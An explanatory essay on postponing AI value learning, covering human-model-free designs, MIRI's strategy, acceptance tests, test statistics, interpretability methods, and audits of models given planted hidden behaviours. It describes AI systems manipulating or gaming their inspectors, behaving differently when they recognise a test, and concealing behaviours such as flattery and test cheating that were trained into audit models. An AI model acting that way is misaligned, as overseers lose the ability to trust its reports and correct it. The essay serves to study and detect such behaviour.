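# What Postponing AI Value Learning Is Supposed to Wait For

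## What is postponed, and why waiting is proposed

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that tries to get an AI system to infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or judgements, so that programmers don't have to specify it by hand. A calendar assistant does this in a small way when it stops offering meetings before ten because its owner keeps declining them. In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Petersen (2020) gives the usual reason for wanting very capable systems to do much more of it: human values seem too complex to program explicitly, so the best hope may be a machine that learns them.

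To learn what people want, an AI system needs a human model, which is any part of the system that represents how people think, choose, approve or react. A film-streaming service has a small one that predicts whether a given subscriber will finish a given film. A human-model-free system has little or no human model, because its developers have restricted its training and tasks. A program that learns Go only by playing against itself becomes very good at the game but learns almost nothing about the people who play it.

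Some researchers think developers should first build advanced AI that has no models of humans, use it for science and engineering, and wait to teach AI human values until better tools exist. The parts of this proposal come from several people, most of whom have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and not all of the parts fit together closely.

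Proposals to postpone value learning mainly concern the ambitious kind. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes a spectrum in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. At the ambitious end, a system learns someone's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing her goals after her death. At the narrow end, it learns that she wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix one bug without adding others. The ambitious version is hard because people are unsure and inconsistent about questions such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and because the system would have to extrapolate to population ethics and to technologies nobody has seen. *What is narrow value learning?* points out that people have not even developed criteria for judging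 situations no human has encountered. If Christiano is right that it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power, waiting for faster computers will not be enough.

### The case against human models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, start from the gap between what people want on reflection and the procedures they use to evaluate outcomes, such as giving approval or going by what looks good in the time available. Human models capture the procedures. A system that optimises hard against a model of approval may therefore produce outputs that win approval but fail to give people what they want, a case of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it).

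Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is designing a mass transit system for a new city. Developers run an AI system on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and get back sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should trust the system with the real city depends on whether it models humans. If it does not, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the design may look good partly because the system used information about the inspectors. In their terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the process that audits them, so the audit is less independent.

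Suppose, for illustration, that half of the designs a system might produce are good, and that good designs always pass inspection. If one bad design in ten also passes, an approved design is good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system has learned what inspectors overlook, and eight bad designs in ten pass, the probability drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. In both cases the inspectors approve a design that looks good, and they cannot tell from the design which case they are in.

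Leaving human models out does not remove the problem entirely. When auditors find a flaw, developers reject the design and debug the system, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the auditors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the one a human model creates, because it acts only between versions of a system, while a system with a human model can optimise against the auditors all the time.

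An experiment the same year showed something like this effect. For OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers used 60,000 human comparisons to train a language model to write summaries. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, against 96.7% in reference summaries written by people. The hired labellers strongly preferred the copies, apparently because a copied sentence is quick to check, while the researchers thought the reference summaries captured the message better. The same feedback that pushed the model towards what labellers would readily approve also made it more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 of the trained model's were accurate, against 6 from the model without that training.

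Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is that any first system may differ from its design through confusion or coding errors, and that errors do more damage in a system full of information about what people value. If the sign of its objective were flipped, a puzzle-solver would be a nuisance, but a system that had learned human preferences would pursue their opposite and so aim at the worst outcomes. OpenAI's researchers encountered a small version of this when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward and also the sign of a penalty that kept the text close to natural language. The first error alone would usually have produced gibberish. With both, the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, which labellers had been told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

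Bugs can also lead to manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its operators can more easily find the loopholes they will overlook, and Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small design change separates modelling people from manipulating them. There is also a security problem, because if a system accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, an outside party can extort concessions from it by threatening those values.

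Two further worries rest on a stronger assumption, that modelling human preferences tends to create something human-like inside the machine. One is "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating a morally relevant being that exists within a computation. If a detailed simulation of a person can suffer, running it carelessly does harm. The other worry is that unexpected agents could emerge. A system that must predict goal-directed reasoners may end up searching through a space that contains such reasoners, and one of them may have goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling adds only a little to this last risk. The case for waiting rests mainly on the audit and bug arguments, which don't depend on a theory of machine consciousness.

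They also did not regard the case for avoiding human models as decisive. A system that models nobody is hard to put to good use, because someone must first turn a useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people. Some information about people gets in anyway, since even an abstract puzzle reflects whoever designed it. And modelling humans may be the best way to get high performance. They thought developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it is worth doing only if it is done very well. They also thought systems that learn in virtual worlds were much less likely to acquire human models than systems that learn from human text and video. But the leading models of 2026 learn first from vast amounts of human writing, so a system without human models would need its own line of development.

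### Two designs

The older of the two best-known designs comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. Bostrom calls this a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

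Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* narrows the idea further, to an AI that may understand matter and technology extremely well but whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list of models allows. The restriction is meant to avoid dangers including deception and manipulation of the programmers, mind crime, and recursive self-improvement. The designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, or to model anything humans have partly shaped, which includes most things in a city. Arbital concedes that the restriction is "very severe".

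A sceptical commenter on the Arbital page writes that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and that a system that stays safe only until it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw that will cause trouble in another way. The second objection is more serious. One possible reply is that a ban on human models could be one layer of protection among several, and the Arbital page does say that most of the other safety problems would still need solving.

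Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, applies the idea to machine learning. In STEM AI, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure it is not thinking about anything else. Hubinger hopes that such a system would be much less able to trick people, but objects that it could not be used for alignment work. A model that considers only permitted topics might also create other models that consider forbidden ones. Transparency tools are a form of interpretability, so this design needs from the start some of what waiting is meant to produce.

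### MIRI's two steps

The proposal is to build a safer first system and leave the hard questions about values until afterwards. The fullest argument for waiting appears in a fundraising post by MIRI (2017). MIRI works backward from a good long-run future, repeatedly asking what would most likely have brought about each step, until it reaches something people can do now.

MIRI held that people can say very little with confidence about what a desirable long-run future looks like, and that anyone who rushes to lock in a particular conception is likely to make catastrophic mistakes in the goal and in carrying it out. So humanity first needs a "stable period" in which to gather the knowledge and abilities to reach sound conclusions. MIRI's examples were decision-makers with better judgement and reasoning skills, and a full solution to the alignment problem for autonomous AGI. Ambitious value learning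 belongs in this stable period.

A stable period cannot start while AGI threatens catastrophe within decades, because decisions made under that pressure would probably go badly. Someone must first end that danger, which MIRI expected to require new technology. It thought the most likely way to get this technology in time was a task-based AGI that automated a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering. To keep alignment manageable, its developers should give it only the minimum capabilities for those jobs. They would also need a technological lead, tight security, and a strong understanding of which cognitive problems each part of the system was solving. To make this understanding possible, researchers would have to steer early towards designs that people can understand. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met these conditions.

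The scheme is to end the danger with a limited system, then settle the questions about values without a deadline. The first system could be a behaviorist genie, which would work without models of humans, but the scheme does not require this. It does require a good deal of understanding before the first system runs, so some of the tools must be developed before the danger ends.

MIRI has given up on the first step in that form. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) recalled an admission from 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge had changed drastically. By that December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. The newer plan still includes a stable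 period, but relies on a treaty instead of an AGI to make it possible. Someone can therefore accept the case for waiting without seeing a need for a human-model-free system.

### What may not be postponable

The first step still requires some value learning, even if the ambitious kind is postponed. Arbital puts task-based AGI on the narrow side of Christiano's spectrum from narrow to ambitious value learning. Telling a system to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects might be simpler than describing everything people value, but it is still difficult. In the comments on the Arbital page, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a system must know about its user to do even such a limited task safely.

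Christiano compared a genie, which asks a human for each short-term objective, with an agent that predicts what the human would say if asked. He argued that asking would soon become impractical because a human would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. He also doubted that asking added much safety, since he thought a system would need similarly good predictions about the user to carry out instructions well. He saw little hope for a direct command like "do no harm" unless the system predicted what the user would call a harm.

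Yudkowsky replied with the example of asking an AI to make a burrito. He thought it plausibly a lot easier to get a cautious, low-impact genie to do this than to get a system that correctly predicts what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making on society. The genie would try to avoid unnecessary effects, and would report any large effects it expected so that the user could check them. Because it would not model the user, it would sometimes avoid harmless effects and ask for pointless checks. He did not think this was trivial to achieve, since a naive version would rearrange the whole universe to minimise "impact".

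Christiano proposed a thought experiment to isolate the disagreement. For any genie that behaves safely with a human involved, one could build a second system that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of the human's answer. The second system can fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. Christiano expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since a competent predictor would hardly ever expect him to give an order that predictably led to his own death.

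Yudkowsky (2015) granted much of this, "so long as nothing goes wrong", but he expected the genies worth building to predict badly at the critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The guess is reasonable given the AI's data but absurd to the human. Yudkowsky saw such cases as the reason to keep asking real people.

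They did not settle it. Christiano conceded that "do no harm" might have been an unfairly ambitious paraphrase, but he still doubted that the low-impact version was an easier problem. Much seems to depend on the task. Proving a theorem has almost no side effects that people need to be asked about, and for a burrito, a crude count of side effects plus a human check may be enough. A transit system is for people to use, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to specify one without modelling those people at all. A first system that works only on mathematics or the physical sciences could postpone nearly all value learning, while one that acts among people could postpone only the ambitious part.

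Christiano favored a milder form of postponement. He argued on Arbital that a narrow value learner could reliably learn goals such as keeping its users in effective control, and help people deliberate about the rest in their own time. This defers the same hard questions but keeps the AI's model of humans. Anyone who wants the stricter version, which removes that model, has to show that the model is dangerous enough in a narrow value learner to justify the loss of usefulness.

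On either version, ambitious value learning waits for better tools, and writers on the subject usually name four. Interpretability methods, which examine a trained network's internals to find out what it represents and computes, would let people check what a system had learned about their values. Formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely written requirement, would provide a guarantee, so people could rely somewhat less on testing. Better theory would explain what it means for a person or a machine to have values, and whether any amount of evidence could determine what those values are. Human enhancement and whole-brain emulation (simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that it thinks as that person does) would supply more capable researchers to work on whatever the other tools leave unsolved.

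## Writing down what each tool must do before the wait can end

Anyone who postpones value learning until better tools exist also has to decide when the tools are good enough. Without a written condition, a developer in a hurry could declare interpretability ready next year, and a critic could still dispute that in fifty years, without either contradicting the plan. The proposal is also hard to judge today, because the wait might last ten years or the tool might be impossible to build. The remedy is an acceptance test, a condition set in advance that a tool must meet before it counts as ready.

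### The conditions on offer

Existing proposals are vague about when the wait can end. *Thoughts on Human Models* contains no end condition. Kumar and Garrabrant want developers to model humans very well or not at all, but they don't say what would count as very well. In 2017 MIRI wanted its stable period to last until people had "whatever capabilities and knowledge are required" for sound conclusions about the long run. That condition is correct, but it doesn't specify how to tell when the period is over.

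MIRI's 2024 strategy update called for a halt until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in its understanding of the relevant phenomena, had "drastically changed". MIRI didn't say which phenomena these were, how large a change would be enough, or who would judge. Taken literally, the condition could be met by a discovery that gives a reason to keep waiting, such as a proof that no amount of evidence about people's behaviour can reveal their values. MIRI's second condition was that developers could keep their AI systems away from malicious or careless people. This is easier to test, because a hired team can try to steal one.

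In the same update, MIRI conceded that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to proceed. It mentioned an idea from Nate Soares, one of its leaders, that researchers should pursue human enhancement or whole-brain emulation instead of AGI, partly because the criteria for success would be much clearer.

Later wordings are a little better. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's halt lasts until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". This specifies what people must be confident about, but not what would justify their confidence. A public statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe and controllable. Pollsters could check both conditions,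 but the scientific consensus could be wrong.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover a single state's withdrawal. Finke wants a condition for relaxing limits on AI to track the real risk and be easy to verify, but notes that these aims usually conflict. For example, a fixed time limit is trivial to verify but tracks the risk badly, while progress in preparedness, which includes alignment and interpretability research, tracks it well but is harder to verify. Companies with money at stake will also work to satisfy whatever condition the treaty contains, whether or not doing so serves the treaty's purpose.

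MIRI's 2017 post contains one requirement that an outsider could check, which is that developers must be able to "explicitly state and check" every basic assumption behind their account of why the system is aligned and effective. MIRI meant this for the first, limited AGI, but it applies just as well to a value learner. An auditor could ask for the list of assumptions and mark the ones nobody has checked.

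### Four difficulties and four tests

The table pairs each difficulty of value learning with the tool that should remove it and a possible test. The tests are illustrations, and no developer or government has adopted them.

| Difficulty | Tool | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Many different values fit the same behaviour | Better theory | Theorists prove, from stated assumptions about how people make mistakes, that obtainable evidence leaves only values that agree on the decisions the system will face. Independent experimenters then check the assumptions on real people. |
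| Looking good replaces being good | Interpretability | One team trains many systems and secretly gives some of them the aim of pleasing inspectors. A second team, which sees only the internals, picks these out with miss and false-alarm rates below limits set beforehand, even when the first team has trained the systems to hide the aim. |
| Developers implement the design wrongly | Formal verification | A proof checker accepts a proof about the system that will actually run, not a simplified copy. Reviewers also find most of the errors that colleagues have deliberately planted in the specification. |
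| Researchers are not able enough | Enhancement or emulation | Enhanced or emulated researchers solve alignment problems, chosen beforehand, that comparable researchers with the same time and AI assistance could not solve. |

A woman who pays for a gym and never goes may value rest more than fitness, or she may value fitness but lack willpower. Her attendance record fits both explanations, and more of the same data won't show which is true. A theory passes the first test only if it identifies other evidence that would, or shows that the system's decisions don't depend on the answer.

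Passing one test does little to resolve the other difficulties. Perfect interpretability would show inspectors exactly which values a system had learned, but not whether those were the right ones. A proof covers only what the specification contains. It would have caught the flipped sign in OpenAI's code if somebody had specified which way the reward should point, but nobody can yet write an equivalent specification for everything people value. Formal verification therefore can't pass its test for ambitious value learning until theory passes its own test. Enhancement would produce abler researchers, but that alone would remove none of the first three difficulties, so even if enhancement passed its test, the wait would continue while those researchers worked.

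Some difficulties have no row, such as whether a simulated person can suffer. Interpretability might show that a system runs a detailed model of somebody, and formal verification might prove that the model stays below a certain size, but neither would settle whether the model feels anything. Whole-brain emulation makes the question more urgent, since researchers would probably have to run early, faulty emulations to learn how to make good ones. They could set a cautious limit on detail, but they wouldn't know whether it was the right limit.

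The four tools also do little about extortion, which becomes more worrying as value learning improves. And when people disagree, somebody has to decide whose values count. Better theory may clarify the options, but the choice is partly political.

### How many clean trials are enough

Several of these tests require numbers, and the numbers get large quickly. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

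*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. After 300 it is about 1%. To get it down to one in a million, testers need about 3 million clean trials. If a person had to spend ten minutes judging each one, that would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Even that bound may not be strict enough, since a system making a million important decisions a day could still fail daily.

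These figures apply to independent trials, but test questions often come in related groups. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with groups of 25 questions and a correlation of just 0.1 between answers within a group, a test provides as much information as one with about 29% as many independent questions. The 300 trials are then worth fewer than 90 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to a little over 3%.

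A clean record also covers only the kinds of situations the testers sampled. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test requests about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Ordinary queries aren't attacks, so this doesn't show that the tests fail to represent real attackers. But without an assumption connecting the test cases to real use, even a perfect score puts no limit on the failure rate there. This is a particular problem for ambitious value learning, where the important cases include technologies and societies that don't exist yet.

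Testers can partly allow for failures they haven't seen. If many kinds of failure appear only once in a sample, there are probably other kinds that haven't appeared yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an upper limit on the probability of these unseen failures that remains valid as testing continues. The paper compares this limit with the true probability in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961. This comparison required the whole collection, and nobody has a complete collection of a value learner's future uses.

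Kaur considers testing useful for failures that occur about once in a hundred cases, since existing test sets are often large enough. But suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from half that rate, and 92,097 to do the same for a rate of one in 10,000. Kaur argues that when larger tests become impractical, other kinds of evidence are needed. Interpretability and formal verification might provide it, which is one good reason to want them.

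These tools have error rates too. An interpretability tool might detect 99% of bad systems and raise a false alarm on 1% of good ones. If one system in 1,000 is bad, then among 100,000 systems the tool catches 99 of the 100 bad ones and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 good ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

Developers who see ten false alarms for every real one will be tempted to ignore the alarms. A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, because a system flagged by both would have about a 91% chance of being bad. The first detector alone is better at clearing systems, since only one of the nearly 99,000 it passes is bad. But that result depends on how common bad systems are, which nobody knows for value learners. If half are bad, 1% of the systems that pass are bad, which is a poor result for systems with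 great power over the future.

### Systems that can recognise the test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. If it can recognize a test, 3 million clean trials show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy when it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much testers can learn from any number of trials.

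Value learners are hard to test because their model of people probably includes the people who test them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare human modelling to studying past exam papers instead of the subject. The higher a student scores this way, the less the score shows about what the student knows. A system could study an acceptance test published in advance like a past paper, so developers should publish the pass mark and the method but keep the test cases secret.

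Kaur recommends checking the test on a "positive control", a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If the test finds the ability in nine controls out of ten and rarely flags safe models, a clean result is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. Laboratories often build such controls but almost never report how many the test catches. Controls that don't try to hide the ability will also make the test look better than it is. Suppose the detector with 99% sensitivity catches only half of the bad systems that try to evade it. If one system in 1,000 is bad, passing the test then lowers the chance that a system is bad only to about one in 2,000. The interpretability test in the table therefore includes systems trained to hide, although they may hide differently from a system that learned to do so on its own.

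People searching for a system's failures can miss them even when the system is not deceptive. Finke describes a test of defences against misuse in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people found methods within five days that worked on all ten.

### Safety cases and thresholds as models

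Other industries use safety cases for this purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies.

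Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have lost much of what makes safety cases work. In most of them, developers argue, when a model is ready for release, that they have found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they base their case for safety mainly on design decisions made throughout development. This suggests that an acceptance test for a value learner should cover how the system acquired its model of people as well as how it uses that model. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", an exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

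They also object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the argument should change as engineers learn about the system. This seems right about the argument but not about what the argument must show. Developers could set the claim and the tolerable failure rate before they see any results, and decide later how to show that the system meets them.

Setting the tolerable rate is the hard part. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-critical industries usually judge a risk by its severity and likelihood, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Developers can use these thresholds to decide when to start taking more care, but not when they have taken enough. Multiplying severity by likelihood also works poorly for human extinction because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, the severity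 seems infinite, so even a negligible chance would be too much. British regulators avoid this problem by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when the burden of reducing a risk further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For postponement, that burden is more waiting, so someone would have to estimate how much risk another year would remove.

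Published thresholds rarely come with such estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a version of Anthropic's policy that required an "affirmative case" for models able to do advanced AI research, in which the company would identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. This requirement is close to an acceptance test, but the paper found little justification for thinking the chosen safeguards would be sufficient. The policy also made the required safeguards depend partly on what competitors did, so a careless competitor could weaken the requirement.

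OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, has the same gap. It proposes that developers show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each capability threshold, but a company that decides for itself what is sufficient can always pass. The education technologist Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safety before each step is more than most companies have accepted.

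Finke suggests a way to begin before anyone knows the right test. States would limit AI development for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to the states' approval. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Developers who postpone value learning could do something similar, with an outside body writing the tests while they wait. They would need to settle at the start what happens if nobody agrees on a test, because otherwise anyone who preferred the default could get it by refusing to agree.

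## Judging whether interpretability is good enough

Value learning needs interpretability for two things. Researchers must be able to find and check a network's representation of what people want. They must also be able to tell whether a system models people to serve them or to manipulate them.

It is hard to tell whether an AI system is serving people or manipulating them, because an honest adviser and a con artist need much the same knowledge. Suppose an AI system that designs a transit network represents the fact that its inspectors rarely read the evening timetables. An honest system could use this to draw their attention to poor evening service, while a manipulative one could use it to decide where to hide poor service. Researchers who find this representation also need to trace how the system uses it to know which kind of system they have.

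### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

Two years after *Thoughts on Human Models*, Garrabrant had come to see this as the strongest reason to avoid human models. In a discussion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, he guessed that twenty years of serious effort might teach people to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope of telling whether a system was trying to manipulate its overseers or legitimately trying to help them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. Developers would have to distinguish thinking about people from thinking about physics, which is fairly easy, instead of distinguishing manipulation from other thinking about people.

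Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more hopeful about it. Both of them used "oversight" to include reading a network's internals, training a system on situations designed to make it fail, checking what it would have done in other circumstances, and giving it feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers. Shah conceded that feedback on reasoning also teaches a system about people. It might give a physics system ten times as much information about people (he made up the number), but a marketing system only 1% more. The concession therefore matters most for systems like the physics one, which are the kind Garrabrant wants to build.

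Shah also thought that keeping a system ignorant of people would stop protecting them once it became capable enough. A system only somewhat smarter than humans can hardly plot against people it doesn't model. But a far more capable one that has goals may want more resources, start studying the people who control them, and learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should run such a system forever. Leaving out human models makes it easier to define which thoughts are forbidden, but he admitted at the start that a system that doesn't learn to reason from people may reason in an alien way that people find hard to follow.

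By the end, Garrabrant claimed only that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, so researchers should work on both. Shah still thought a plan built on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Much of the disagreement is about how good the tools for looking inside a network can get.

### How the methods work

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at every layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. A toy network with two numbers per text is enough to show how the main methods differ.

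The simplest method is a probe. Researchers label texts, for example as about Texas or not, and record the network's activations on each. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. Suppose the toy network gives (3, 0) for texts about Texas, (3, 2) for texts about Texas and capital cities, (0, 2) for capital cities alone and (0, 0) for neither. The fitted probe classifies a text as about Texas if the first number is above 1.5. Probes take little compute, but researchers must already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it.

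In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that the company's researchers found that most single neurons in a language model responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders address this problem and need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each of the model's activations by adding a few of them together, with a training penalty for using many at once. Researchers, or another AI model, then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

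Suppose the toy network's features are Texas (1, 0), capital cities (0, 1) and country music (−1, −1). The activation (3, 2) could be three parts Texas and two parts capital cities. It could also be four parts Texas, three parts capital cities and one part country music, but the penalty favours the simpler combination. If the network processes a text about a country singer from Texas, three parts Texas and three parts country music give (0, −3). The probe misses Texas because the first number is zero and its training included no texts about music. An ideal sparse autoencoder would still find both features, so many researchers expected features to work better than probes in unfamiliar situations.

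Circuit tracing shows how features affect one another. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The Dallas feature activates the Texas feature, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. Researchers can check a circuit by turning features up or down. If they suppress the Texas feature and strengthen the California feature, the answer should change to Sacramento. If the answer stays the same, the network may have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

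In the transit system, a probe or a feature could reveal that the network represents the inspectors' blind spots. Only something like a circuit would show whether that representation influences what the system points out or hides. Circuits were also the least developed of the three methods when Amodei wrote. Anthropic's researchers had found a small number by hand and expected a single model to contain millions. They had gone further with features, finding over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case they had found at most 3%.

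### Features against simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features carry over better. They trained detectors to tell from the activations of Gemma 2, a small open model, whether a user was asking for something harmful. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from other datasets for testing, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous instruction and asked for synonyms of its key words.

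The probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request from the unfamiliar set above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single feature matched this, even on the training examples. About 20 features together did as well as the probe on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe given the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals also did worse on the unfamiliar set, so the rebuilding had lost some relevant information.

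The team couldn't tell whether it had trained its autoencoders badly or whether harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a model's concepts. It made basic research on the method a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar disappointments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers recall that they wanted the autoencoders to win, but good early results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong method for comparison.

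The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed such differences before comparing the methods, which means the autoencoders contributed to the near-perfect score of the probe that outperformed them. The researchers suspect they could have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

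The difficulty for value learning is getting labelled examples. People can sort thousands of requests into harmful and harmless, and they could just as easily separate texts about physics from texts about people. But they have no such collection of examples of a capable system secretly manipulating its overseers, because they can identify only the cases in which the manipulation failed. This supports Garrabrant's view that one distinction is much easier to draw than the other, but not his view that the harder one is hopeless, since researchers can make their own examples by training models to have hidden faults.

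### Audits of models with planted faults

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a high score from its training process, regardless of what people wanted, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors then tried to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded, and Amodei writes that some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools. Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of similar teams, three successes would be compatible with any true rate between about 19% and 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, and auditors who already know the answer can't repeat the experiment.

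*AuditBench* is a much larger experiment in which an AI agent replaces the human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a gentler or a harsher method, which produced 56 models in all. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

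Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text outside the chat format, and the agent read the results. White-box tools, which read or alter a network's activations, did worse. On the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the gentler training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the harsher training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them, even though that training had penalised only what the models said.

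Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With one version of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It used the autoencoder's features about regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask. With two of the black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

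More often, the agent failed to use what the tools showed it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool strengthened an activation direction associated with honesty. The altered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, the agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

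In the planted behaviour closest to pleasing inspectors, models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but a tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

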